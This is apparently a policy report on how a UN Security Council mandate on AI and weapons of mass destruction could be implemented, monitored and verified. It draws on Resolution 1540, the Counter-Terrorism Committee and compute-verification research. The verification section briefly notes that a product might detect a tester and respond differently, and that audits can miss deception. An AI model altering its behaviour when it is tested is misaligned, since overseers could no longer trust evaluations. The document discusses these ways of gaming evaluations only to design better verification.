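The Gambia is still near the beginning of this process. It asked the 1540 Committee for assistance in May 2026, 22 years after the resolution, and held a two-day workshop in July to find gaps in its laws and institutions, according to The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026). In a speech read out by an official, the defence minister said the country neither has nor makes weapons of mass destruction, but traffickers might use its ports, airport and borders. The European Union's ambassador said the EU had provided more than €6 million since 2006 for disarmament and non-proliferation work around the world, or roughly €300,000 a year. Other donors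 also contribute.

An AI mandate would meet the same obstacles, and the shortage of staff would probably be worse. A government can train a customs officer in a few weeks to recognise a controlled valve. Testing whether an AI model can help someone misuse pathogens takes rare skills, and AI companies can pay people who have them far more than a ministry can.

### What states have reported

The Security Council asked states to file a first report by October 2004 on how they were implementing Resolution 1540. By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had done so, according to the United Nations. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023) gave the same figure, so it appears that none of the remaining eight states filed a report in the following two years.

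Of the 430 reports states had submitted by April 2016, 331 arrived between 2004 and 2008. Sixty-three states had reported only once. A first report is also weak evidence about a state's laws. In an early assessment for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ahlström found that many states had missed the deadline and that the reports received suggested the resolution had had little impact on national laws and practices.

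By August 2025, 48 states had submitted voluntary plans for implementing Resolution 1540, up from 25 in April 2016. A plan is better evidence of effort than a report because several ministries usually have to agree on it, but it only describes what a government intends to do.

The Committee's chair also told the Council in August 2025 that the Committee had received 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. This cannot be the total since 2004, because the 1540 Committee (2016) had already counted requests from 59 states in a background paper for its earlier review. The 2025 figure presumably covers a shorter period or only requests that were still open. A low number of requests does not mean that few states need help. In 2022 the Committee received no new requests that it needed to match with a donor, although eight states had still not submitted a first report.

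### How the matrix works and what it shows

The 1540 matrix is a better source on laws than the national reports. The Committee's experts fill in a matrix for each state from its reports and, increasingly, from laws and other official documents that they find on their own. A Committee working group checks the drafts, and states can comment on them before the Committee approves and publishes them. In 2016 each matrix had 332 fields for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution, or 64,076 possible measures across all 193 states. The experts had found 30,632 of these measures, or 48%.

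| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban non-state actors from the weapons (paragraph 2) | 61% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| Account for, secure and protect materials (paragraph 3(a) and (b)) | 53% | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| Control borders and exports (paragraph 3(c) and (d)) | 44% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| All duties | 51% | 50% | 42% | 48% |

States were much better at banning weapons than at controlling the materials for them. A ban can be a few lines in a criminal code, while a rule on storing pathogens needs an agency that knows which laboratories have them. States did worst at securing biological materials, the area closest to the AI danger with the most evidence behind it. Implementation rates ranged from 28% in Africa to 85% in the group of Western European and other states.

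Some states' laws had no penalties, which made them weaker still. In 2016, 129 states had a law against making biological weapons, but only 105 had a penalty or other measure to enforce it. The gap was largest for nuclear materials. The Committee credited 179 states with a legal framework to account for nuclear materials in production, mainly because they had safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only 108 had enforcement measures. These figures mostly reflect penalties on paper, so a state could have every enforcement field filled in without ever having inspected a laboratory or charged anyone.

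The matrix also gives every field the same weight, whatever industry a country has, so a missing rule on reactor fuel counts equally against France and Tonga. The totals can also change without any change in the law. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of states with a law on accounting for biological materials in production fell from at least 62 to 52, and the Committee attributed the drop in this group of measures to a stricter reading of the laws. Some of the apparent gains came from older laws that the experts had previously missed.

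The share of possible measures recorded rose by seven percentage points over five years, from about 41% to 48%. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) describes this as a seven per cent increase, which is easy to misread because the number of measures in the average state rose by about 19%, from 134 to 159.

That is real progress, but slower than before. The average state gained about 14 measures a year from 2008 to 2011, then five a year until 2016. At five a year, it would need about 35 more years to fill every field. This figure illustrates the pace and is not a forecast, since some fields hardly matter in some countries.

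The Committee completed another review in 2022. In March 2023, its chair told the Council that there had been "steady progress", though it varied by duty, weapon and region, and that full implementation "remains a long-term task". The Committee had called it a long-term task in 2016, and its next chair did so again in August 2025.

### Whether Resolution 1540 caused the new laws

It is hard to tell how many of these laws exist because of the resolution. De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, finds a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons over 18 years, which coincides with the adoption of Resolution 1540. But more states joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the same period, and it also requires them to legislate. Governments were also passing laws to implement anti-terrorism treaties and meet international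 standards on illicit finance. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019) finds that states had implemented fewer than half of the obligations, and notes that there has been little analysis of why some countries do better than others. No study seems to have separated the effect of the resolution from these other causes.

The matrix allows a rough test, because some duties in Resolution 1540 are not required by any treaty. If treaties were the main reason states implemented the resolution, states should be slower to carry out those duties.

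Delivery systems for nuclear weapons fit this prediction well. According to the Committee, neither the non-proliferation treaties nor the anti-terrorism conventions cover them, and the number of states with a relevant law rose from 40 in 2011 to 41 in 2016. Biological security also fits, since the Biological Weapons Convention and similar instruments contain relatively few binding rules on it, according to the Committee's background paper.

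The transport of chemical weapons is a counterexample. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require states to ban it, yet the number that did rose from 50 to 106 over the same five years. The way the experts read the laws could explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

The resolution therefore probably had some effect of its own, though states seem to have legislated more readily where a treaty required the same thing. This is discouraging for an AI mandate, because no treaty requires states to test or secure AI models. The closest parallels in the matrix are nuclear delivery systems and biological security, where implementation has been poor. A ban on using AI to make a biological weapon would do better, since many states could rely on the laws they already have.

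The regional figures offer a more encouraging sign. The Committee links a ten-point rise in Africa to its work with the African Union. The rise is weak evidence that this work helped, because states that started with few measures gained about 12 points on average, whatever their region, while states that started with many gained only about four. Eastern Europe's ten-point rise is more suggestive, because the region already had one of the highest rates. Most of its states belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had a programme to help members implement the resolution. An AI mandate might do well to fund such regional bodies from the start, although one region's record does not prove that the help caused the rise.

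### What universal duties would add for AI

An average of 48% would be much more alarming if the missing laws were in the countries that mattered most than if they were elsewhere. The Committee found that regions that used less nuclear energy had done less to control nuclear materials. One region had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. A country with no reactor does little harm by neglecting its rules on reactor fuel. According to the United Nations, one speaker at the Committee's 2016 consultations said that such countries needed no help with nuclear materials, but also thought that states should harmonise their laws to prevent weak links. If a terrorist flees from one country to another, for example, the second can extradite or prosecute him more easily when both have the same law.

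Frontier AI is concentrated in fewer countries than nuclear energy. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, with a few in countries such as Britain and France. If those countries required testing and safeguards, they would cover almost every leading model today. In the other 180 or so states, a law on developers would mainly guard against a company moving or starting up there later. Such laws will become more valuable as the computing power needed to build a dangerous model falls, because companies in more countries will then be able to build one.

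Open-weight models look like the best argument for universal duties, because people can run them anywhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put them about four months behind the best closed models in 2026. If dangerous capabilities followed the same pattern, someone could download a model similar to the best closed ones, and remove its safeguards, only about four months later. That is a big assumption, because the figure refers to general ability, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

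Although people can run open-weight models anywhere, the companies that publish the strongest ones are also in a few countries, above all China, and only those countries can stop the first release. Once a model is out, laws in every other state would do little to control the model itself. Universal duties would help more with catching people who misuse it, warning other governments about them and keeping them from buying what they need.

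The duties in the illustrative text therefore don't all need the same coverage:

| Duty | Where it matters most | What could happen if another state had no law |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence | Every state | A suspect could escape prosecution or extradition there |
| Testing, safeguards and limits on publication | The few states with leading developers | A developer could move there later |
| Protection of model weights | States with developers or large data centres | A company could store a poorly protected copy there |
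| Customer checks by cloud providers | States with large data centres | A customer refused elsewhere could rent computing power there |
| DNA screening | States with companies that sell DNA or machines that make it | A buyer could order from there by post |
| Incident reports and warnings | Reports from companies in a few states, a contact point in all | A warning might reach nobody who could act on it |

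Of the duties on companies, DNA screening benefits most from applying in every country. Starting a company that sells DNA takes far less money than training a frontier model, and a single careless seller could supply customers in many countries.

The Council could use these differences to set priorities, which the 1540 Committee's experts were never able to do. It could give states with leading developers six months to impose testing and safeguards, and give all states two years to create the criminal offence and name a contact point. A country with no AI industry could start with a one-sentence law that bans the release of any model described in the annex until the country has a regulator. Such a law would cost almost nothing and would remove a safe haven.

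The Council could apply the shorter deadline to any state where a company trains such a model, without naming countries. This would answer most of the possible objection that separate deadlines treat states differently. The United States and China would still see that the shorter deadline was meant for them, and either could veto the resolution.

### What could change while a parliament legislates

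Two years is a reasonable estimate for a country that has to write its first AI law. California was faster with SB 53, which lawmakers introduced in early 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The EU took longer with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Both California and the EU had far more expert staff than most governments do.

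One way to see what such a delay could mean is to look at task horizons, a measure that the research group METR developed. A model's task horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose that the horizon of the best models doubles every four months. Two years would then contain six doublings:

2⁶ = 64

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the Council voted, its successors could do 64-hour tasks, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, by the time the law passed.

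The increase over two years depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be about 11-fold with a doubling every seven months and 256-fold with a doubling every three months. The trend could also slow down or stop.

A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean greater danger, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. A model that can program for a week may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, so a 64-fold increase in the horizon does not mean that an attack becomes 64 times as likely.

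Delay would also make some duties less useful than others. A law against using AI to make a biological weapon would be as useful in two years as today. The same is true of a general duty to test new models for covered capabilities, provided the regulator kept the tests up to date. But a fixed compute threshold or a list of named tools could be badly out of date before the law took effect. Parliaments would therefore do better to put the duties in the law and let the regulator change the technical details. In many countries, though, setting up the regulator would be the slowest part of implementation.

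## The Counter-Terrorism Committee as an institutional model

Even after a government sets up an AI regulator, someone has to check whether it does its job. The Security Council has the most experience of this in counter-terrorism. It created the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) in Resolution 1373, and for about two decades a small UN staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), has visited countries and assessed their laws for the committee. CTED is much larger than the 1540 Committee's Group of Experts and has a more settled routine, so it is an obvious model for monitoring an AI mandate.

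### What Resolution 1373 ordered

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, at a meeting that lasted three minutes. The text, reprinted in a UN press release (2001), first addresses terrorist financing. States must make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt them, and stop anyone on their territory from giving such people money or financial services.

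Paragraph 2 contains almost all the other obligations. States must not support terrorists or give them safe haven. They must treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, help one another with investigations, and use border checks and secure travel documents to stop terrorists from moving around. The Council did not define terrorism, so governments could write these offences as broadly as they liked.

In paragraph 3 of Resolution 1373, the Council only called upon states to share information and join the treaties against terrorism. In paragraph 6 it decided to set up a committee of all its members, but only called on states to report to it within 90 days. The Council later did the same in Resolution 1540, with a different deadline.

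### From written reports to visits

Nearly every government sent the Counter-Terrorism Committee a first report. The International Peace Institute's *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED)* (2012) counts 191 countries, more than have reported on Resolution 1540 in over twenty years. But the committee kept asking for more reports, and only 26 countries sent a fourth. The paper mentions complaints of reporting fatigue, since other Council resolutions on terrorism also required reports. It also mentions disagreement over whether the Council had the authority to make such law.

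The committee also had too few people to read the reports it received. According to the Global Center on Cooperative Security, it relied on a handful of consultants. The University of Notre Dame's *An Action Agenda for Enhancing the United Nations Program on Counter-Terrorism* (2004) found that many UN members wanted a stronger committee that could help with their reports and provide training.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1535 (2004)* (2004) created CTED on 26 March 2004 by endorsing the committee's plan to revitalise itself. Reporting fatigue was probably one reason, along with the shortage of staff. The figure of 26 reports dates from 2012, so it does not show how far reporting had declined by 2004.

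A visit moves part of the work from an overstretched ministry to the UN's own experts, who can ask about things a government would leave out of a report. Yet when the Council adopted Resolution 1540 a month later, it again began by asking for written reports.

### One assessment from start to finish

An assessment starts with a desk survey. In it, CTED's experts describe a country's counter-terrorism measures using information from its government, international organisations and public sources, according to the UN's *Assessments*. They share the survey only with that government.

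The CTC then decides which countries to visit each year, partly based on risk. CTED needs each government's consent to visit and requests it through the country's mission in New York.

A visit usually takes about a week. CTED's experts went to Turkmenistan from 9 to 13 December 2024 with colleagues from INTERPOL, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and a regional anti-money-laundering body, among others, according to the UN. The UN's *Assessment Visit* describes their meetings with federal, provincial and municipal officials in three Canadian cities in February 2023. They had held the first part of Canada's assessment online 21 months earlier because of the pandemic. Visits also include trips to relevant facilities, and at the end the team tells its hosts what it has found.

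The CTC's own description of the process, published by the UN, sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| CTED gives the committee its preliminary findings | Two weeks after the visit |
| CTED sends the government a full draft report | 45 days after the visit |
| The government comments on the draft | 30 days |
| CTED considers the comments and sends the report to the committee | 15 days |
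| The committee adopts the report, and the government says what to keep confidential | 30 days for the government's reply |
| The government reports what it has done about the recommendations | Nine months after it receives the final report |
| The government briefs the committee in person, if the committee asks | Within 15 months |

Once CTED identifies a country's needs during the assessment, it can refer them to other organisations without waiting for the final report. Those organisations then design and deliver the training or equipment.

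Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a government has about a year after the visit before it must explain what it has changed. CTED's *Updated guidelines for enhancing the Committee’s post-visit follow-up* (2018) gave governments six months for this step instead of nine. If a government ignores the draft report, the committee may adopt it without the government's comments. If its response to the recommendations is three months late, a vice-chair of the committee should arrange a meeting with its representatives. The guidelines contain no penalty, so a government that ignores the recommendations faces little more than a meeting in New York.

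### Staff, visits and the 2025 renewal

CTED had 52 staff posts in 2022, all funded from the UN's regular budget, according to the Global Center on Cooperative Security (2022). Ten years earlier, the International Peace Institute put CTED's budget at about $8 million a year and its staff at about forty.

By September 2024 CTED had made 205 visits, some of them online, to 119 countries. It had averaged about ten visits a year since 2004 but had never visited 74 of the UN's 193 members. According to the UN's *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, CTED went to only seven countries in 2025: Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia. At that rate it would need almost 28 years to visit every UN member once.

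The Council last renewed CTED's mandate on 29 December 2025, unanimously and without changing its tasks. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025) explains that members disagreed only about its length. The United States wanted the mandate to end in March 2028, while the other fourteen members wanted the usual four years. They compromised on an end date of 5 January 2029 in Resolution 2810.

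### Comparison with the 1540 experts

| | CTED | 1540 Group of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 52 in 2022, including support staff | Nine, not all of them filled |
| Country visits | The committee chooses the country, then CTED asks for consent | At a country's invitation |
| Activity in 2025 | Seven assessment visits | 26 outreach events of various kinds, with the committee, according to Security Council Report |
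| Subject | Terrorism, including its financing, travel and use of technology | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and non-state actors |
| Committee control | The committee approves the list of visits and can amend reports | Any committee member can block a proposal |
| Findings on each country | Mostly confidential | The 1540 Committee publishes the matrix |

The difference in visits matters more than the difference in staff. The 1540 Committee chair's statement (2025) describes visits as a chance to discuss reports, action plans and assistance, so these visits mostly reach governments that want help. The CTC can at least choose a country that has not asked for a visit, and its members learn something if that country refuses.

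CTED works under the committee's policy guidance, so it is not independent. In practice it has more freedom than the 1540 Committee's experts, partly because the Council agrees more about terrorism than about how to run the 1540 experts. An AI body would probably have a level of freedom closer to that of the 1540 experts, because the permanent members disagree about AI rules.

CTED also covers a much broader subject. The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) counts more than 40 Council counter-terrorism resolutions since Resolution 1373, on matters from aviation security to foreign fighters. Country reports have become longer as a result. An AI mandate limited to WMD would let a much smaller staff study each duty properly, provided the Council did not keep adding subjects.

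### What CTED has achieved

*Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) reviews UN counter-terrorism work, drawing on consultations with more than 100 government officials, UN staff and civil society groups. It credits the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) with a more nuanced approach to country assessments, a strong research team and wider contacts outside government. But it concludes that CTED has little leverage over governments, and that the need for consent and the confidentiality of its reports still limit its effect.

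In the Global Observatory article, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who used to work at CTED, praises CTED's consistent way of assessing countries and says that its visits often make ministries talk to one another. She also reports that CTED sometimes finishes a report long after the visit, if at all. Finland has published its report, but few other governments have, and companies can rarely see one. This makes it harder for outsiders to offer the right help.

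Outsiders have also lost some of the information they once had. The CTC stopped publishing governments' reports on Resolution 1373 after 2006. CTED's global surveys, which compared progress across countries, ended in 2021. That year the Council asked CTED to review how effective its visits and recommendations were, but the review was still unavailable to the public and most of the UN in November 2025. CTED does publish research on general trends, and it has shared 52 visit reports with other UN bodies through a restricted platform.

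It is therefore hard to tell how often governments follow its advice. Switzerland, the Philippines, South Africa and several others have voluntarily told the committee what they did, though each could choose which recommendations to mention. Many of the people whom Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues consulted thought that recommendations based on the findings of UN human rights bodies had little or no effect on governments. Governments probably resist those recommendations more than most, and advice on border equipment may have more effect. Neither assessment measures compliance, so the evidence that CTED is good at finding out what countries lack is stronger than the evidence that it gets them to change.

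### Drones, online content and AI

The CTC has so far handled new technology through advice. It adopted the Delhi Declaration at a special session in India in October 2022, and its members later agreed to write non-binding guiding principles on drones, new financial technology, and information and communication technology.

The principles on drones came out in December 2023, fourteen months after the declaration. Those on financial technology followed in January 2025. The third set would be the natural place for rules on online content, but work on it had not begun by the end of November 2025, according to Security Council Report. There is no separate set on AI.

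Council members have discussed AI and terrorism. In February 2026 the acting head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism told them that terrorists increasingly used AI and other technologies to recruit people, particularly the young. Using AI to recruit people is a different danger from using it to make a pathogen, and principles on online recruitment would not set out how a government should regulate a model with a covered capability.

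The slow pace is discouraging, given that the principles are not binding. Still, an advisory text can be useful when officials do not know how to apply an existing legal duty. An AI committee could likewise issue guidance on model testing and replace it as methods improved, without another Council vote.

### Design of an AI counterpart

The following design is an inference from CTED's record, and nobody has tried it for AI. The body would assess how each country carries out the duties in the illustrative resolution, using desk surveys of all countries and visits to those with leading developers.

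CTED's experts specialise in subjects such as drafting laws, terrorist financing, customs and policing. An AI body would still need lawyers and customs specialists. It would also need people who have tested whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons, security engineers who can judge how well a company protects its model weights, and somebody who understands the trade in synthetic DNA. Perhaps half of a staff of about thirty could have these technical skills, but such people would be hard to recruit.

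The body could borrow some of these people, as CTED borrows INTERPOL officers for a visit. Britain's AI Security Institute and similar national bodies are the obvious sources. But a borrowed tester eventually goes home to a government that may compete with the host. American and Chinese laboratories, for example, would each object to a tester from the other's country. The host would need a right to refuse individuals, but if it refused every qualified person, the committee would record that.

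Assessors would also need access to the companies, because a government's consent to a visit does not give them access to private laboratories. The Council could require countries to give their regulators a right of entry and let them bring UN assessors. The United States would probably reject that. It would be more acceptable for the regulator to arrange interviews with the developer's safety staff and show the assessors a sample of test reports. Some interviews could take place online. The UN (2021) approved a similar method for CTED during the pandemic, with online discussions that could last five days or longer before a shorter trip to the country.

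CTED's confidentiality rules would not protect AI secrets. A government can mark information as confidential only after the committee has adopted the report, and by then diplomats from fifteen countries may have read it. If the report described a weakness in how an American company protected its weights, China and Russia would learn of it before the company had fixed it. The AI body would have to let the host remove such details before the committee saw the draft, and its staff should never take away model weights or the questions used in weapons tests.

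The host could use that right to hide embarrassing findings, so some information should be public by default. A one-page summary could state which laws a country has, which deadlines it has missed, whether it has refused a visit, and whether its regulator has examined any tests. None of this would help an attacker. The summary would be more like the 1540 matrix than a CTED report.

The timetable would also have to be shorter, because a developer might replace the model a national regulator was examining before the government answered CTED's recommendations. Assessors could finish their report in two months and ask for a response within another three. They would do better to examine the regulator's standing procedures than its decision on one model.

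At CTED's 2025 rate, a staff of thirty could make about four visits a year. This estimate is slightly low, because CTED's staff also do research and cover far more subjects. Four visits would cover the United States, China, Britain and France each year and leave none for other countries. Most countries would get only a desk survey of whether they had created the criminal offence, named a contact point and regulated any DNA sellers. That is tolerable, since few of them have AI developers to visit.

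Any cost estimate is rough. CTED's 2012 figures come to about $200,000 per staff member, so a staff of thirty would have cost about $6 million then and might cost $8 million to $9 million after inflation. Higher pay for technical staff and secure computers could bring the total to $10 million to $15 million a year, not including a laboratory for testing models. This is a small sum for the governments involved, but the United States has been asking for deeper cuts to the UN budget. Money from AI companies would be easier to find, but it would ruin the body's credibility.

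The Security Council is more likely to agree to a body modelled on the Counter-Terrorism Committee than to an independent panel like those Russia has vetoed. All fifteen members voted in December 2025 to keep the Committee's Executive Directorate (CTED). Governments probably tolerate CTED partly because they can refuse its visits and keep its reports on them private. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues blame these same features for its limited effect. Sponsors of an AI body would have to decide how much access and publicity they could demand without provoking a permanent member's veto.

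### Assessing regulators or developers

One objection is that CTED's method works for ministries but would fail for AI, because companies make the important decisions. An expert on criminal law can tell from a statute whether it bans terrorist financing, but could not tell from a law on model testing whether a developer's tests were too easy. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues report a similar weakness in CTED's assessments, which may capture formal legal compliance but only partly show how counter-terrorism measures affect people.

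The Council's orders bind states, so the UN body would only need to assess national regulators, which would examine the developers themselves. Resolution 1373 already works this way in finance. Banks do much of the work of finding and freezing terrorist money, and CTED can assess whether a country supervises its banks without auditing any bank itself.

Assessors could answer many useful questions about an AI regulator without access to a model. They could check whether it can demand test results before a release, how many of its staff could understand them, and whether it has ever asked a developer to repeat a test or delay a model. A regulator with two lawyers and no testers would fail such an assessment, whatever its legal powers.

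The reply is less convincing where the regulator looks competent. To find out whether the regulator had approved a poor test, the assessors would have to review some of its decisions and judge the tests themselves. A regulator may also rely on the developer for information, so both could make the same mistake. The body therefore needs its own technical experts and at least a sample of the evidence behind the regulator's decisions. Even then, it could conclude only that the regulator had good reasons for a decision, unless someone independently tested the model.

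Countries without a regulator are simpler to assess. If a company there is training a powerful model, assessors do not need to see the model to report that nobody is supervising it.

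## What could be verified

CTED's visiting teams depend on what governments agree to show them. Verification is stricter because it requires someone independent to check that a party keeps its commitments. Resolution 1540 provides for no such checks, has no inspectors, and sets no penalty for a state that ignores it. According to the United Nations, the 1540 Committee is not a sanctions committee and does not investigate or prosecute alleged violations. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that if a government refuses to cooperate, the Committee can only report to the Council and draw public attention to the refusal.

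### Why states accepted this in 2004

Many of the governments that criticised the draft of Resolution 1540 wanted less oversight. Pakistan told the Council that the resolution's committee would "merely collate and submit" states' reports. But Britain called the committee "the heart of a cooperative approach", and Russia expected it to analyse what states sent. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst thought it unclear whether members had settled that disagreement. The sponsors also had to promise the critics that the text authorised no enforcement, so a draft that included inspectors would probably have lost votes.

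Inspectors also existed already for much of the subject, at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons organisation, and Resolution 1540 left their work alone. Biological weapons were the exception and still are, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Three years later, as the main sponsor of Resolution 1540, it was hardly going to propose inspectors for everyone. (Trump's offer in 2025 to verify the convention with AI suggests more interest in the goal, though not necessarily in inspectors.)

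The duties in Resolution 1540 also mostly served each state's own interest. A government that locks up its pathogens protects its own people first, so its neighbours had some reason to trust it without checking. Duties that slow down AI developers are less clearly in a state's own interest. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a state that takes precautions alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. The United States and China would therefore want much better evidence of each other's compliance than governments accepted in 2004.

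### The law, the regulator and the company

A claim that a state "complies" could mean that it has passed the law, that its regulator enforces the law, or that developers and users obey it. Evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

National laws are the easiest to check because governments publish them. The 1540 matrix mostly covers laws, but its entries are easy to misread. The United Nations warns that an "X" does not necessarily mean a state has fully met its obligation. A question mark means the laws cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant, and a blank means only that neither the state nor the Committee has supplied any information.

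Most evidence of enforcement is in the regulator's own files, such as its records of the tests it demanded and the releases it delayed. But the regulator has an incentive to present itself well, and its government may not want it to find fault with a company the government regards as a national asset. A lack of fines proves little, as is true of a lack of convictions under Resolution 1540.

Checking whether developers comply requires information that the companies hold, such as test results, security records and logs of customer requests. The companies decide what to record, and a record that shows no problems may only mean that the test was easy. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to attest independently to how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety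 properly.

Evidence of misuse by users is on private computers, and the police normally see it only after they suspect somebody. No inspectorate could check hundreds of millions of people. Finding the few who misuse a model is a job for criminal investigators, whatever the Council decides about verification.

### Records of computing facilities

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors combine accounts of declared material with site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines these tools one by one as a possible guide for AI. Inspectors cannot weigh an AI model as they can uranium, so most proposals rely on counting the chips that train and run it.

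Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. Verifiers have to check that what a state declares about its large-scale computing is true, and that no large-scale computing is going on undeclared. A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever task the verifiers did worse. Suppose they had a 90% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared one. The real chance of catching a determined cheat would then be about 20%. A second, independent search method with the same odds would raise it to:

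1 − 0.8² = 36%

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why Baker and colleagues want six separate layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

How soon verification could work depends on what the verifiers need to know. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but that states probably could after about five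 years of serious effort. The two assessments are compatible because counting chips does not show what they are computing.

To find that out, Harack and colleagues suggest installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive information without revealing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one possible component, a way to record what goes in and out of a group of AI chips. These records give raw evidence of how the chips were used, but verifiers would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

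Hidden facilities are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a search by Epoch AI that looked only for large sites and identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced about 78% of the chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones.

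That limit is uncomfortably high for the illustrative mandate, which requires tests for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site a tenth of the size would need about ten months. A biological model at the 10²³ threshold in Executive Order 14110 could be trained in a month on about 100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room. Facility records could therefore support a rule on the largest general models but would be of little use for a rule on small specialised ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their methods cover thousands of chips running for months, partly because checking smaller activities would intrude on far more people.

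Governments could first practise verification on a narrower problem, the export of AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on where exported chips end up would test methods that a later AI agreement might use. In one method, a remote auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre, which the paper rates as relatively established but relatively invasive. The paper adds that such checks detect violations but cannot enforce compliance on their own. Nuclear inspections have the same limit, since the IAEA reports apparent breaches to the Security Council and leaves the response to states.

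### Model evaluations and safeguard audits

An outside evaluation would give the most direct evidence on whether a model has a covered capability. Scher and Thiergart identify three conditions: the evaluators must have the right model, neither side may steal the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. Hardware that runs only code both parties have approved could help with the first two, though present chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. The third is a scientific problem that better security would not solve.

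Testing only the product that customers use would avoid most of the secrecy. But Baker and colleagues note that it would miss systems the developer keeps private, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and change how the product responds.

Anyone can evaluate a published open-weight model without the developer's permission, but the result comes too late to prevent the release unless the developer has to submit the model beforehand. Evaluation may be the best of the five methods for specialised tools, because a small biological model takes little compute to run. The evaluator first has to know that the tool exists, though, and find people who understand its subject.

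Auditors could also check whether a developer's safeguards work in daily use. They would examine filters, account checks, weight security and how staff respond to warnings. A basic audit is possible now if the company cooperates. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

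Even an honest audit can make a model seem safer than it is. If a safeguard fails at random once in every 1,000 dangerous requests, an auditor who makes 300 attempts has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure. With 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. A determined user does not behave randomly, so the true risk could be higher than either audit suggests. An audit of an open-weight model covers only the version the developer released, not the copies that other people have altered.

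### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting has more political support than any other method. Xinhua reports that at the Council's meeting in September 2026, Altman asked for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify AI incidents, and Amodei and Bengio made similar requests. A reporting system could start soon and needs little access to a company's premises. It would show only the failures that companies had noticed and chosen to disclose. If one company filed ten reports and another filed none, the first might be more careless, or it might be the only one looking for failures.

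Delangue suggested going further and making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. This would let outsiders check a company's account of an incident. If the incident involved a pathogen, though, the trace might contain the information the mandate was meant to protect, so only a few cleared officials could see it. Sharing traces would also not help when someone runs an open-weight model at home, because the developer has no trace to share.

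Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes simple and "implementation-ready" but consider their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective. Both views could be right at a large company, where hundreds of employees might know that managers had ignored a bad test result. The more cautious view seems better for a laboratory with five staff, or for a secret project run by a government that can punish its staff. Even so, insiders can reveal things that no sensor can, such as a decision to choose an easy test.

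The last two columns of this table are inferences, since most of the research deals with large general-purpose systems.

| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Open-weight models | Small specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility records | Chip counts now, checks on computations in some years | High | Covers the original training, but little later use | Poor |
| Outside evaluations | Usable now with a cooperative developer, unreliable between rivals | High for closed models, low for published ones | Good, but often too late | Fairly good if someone knows the model exists |
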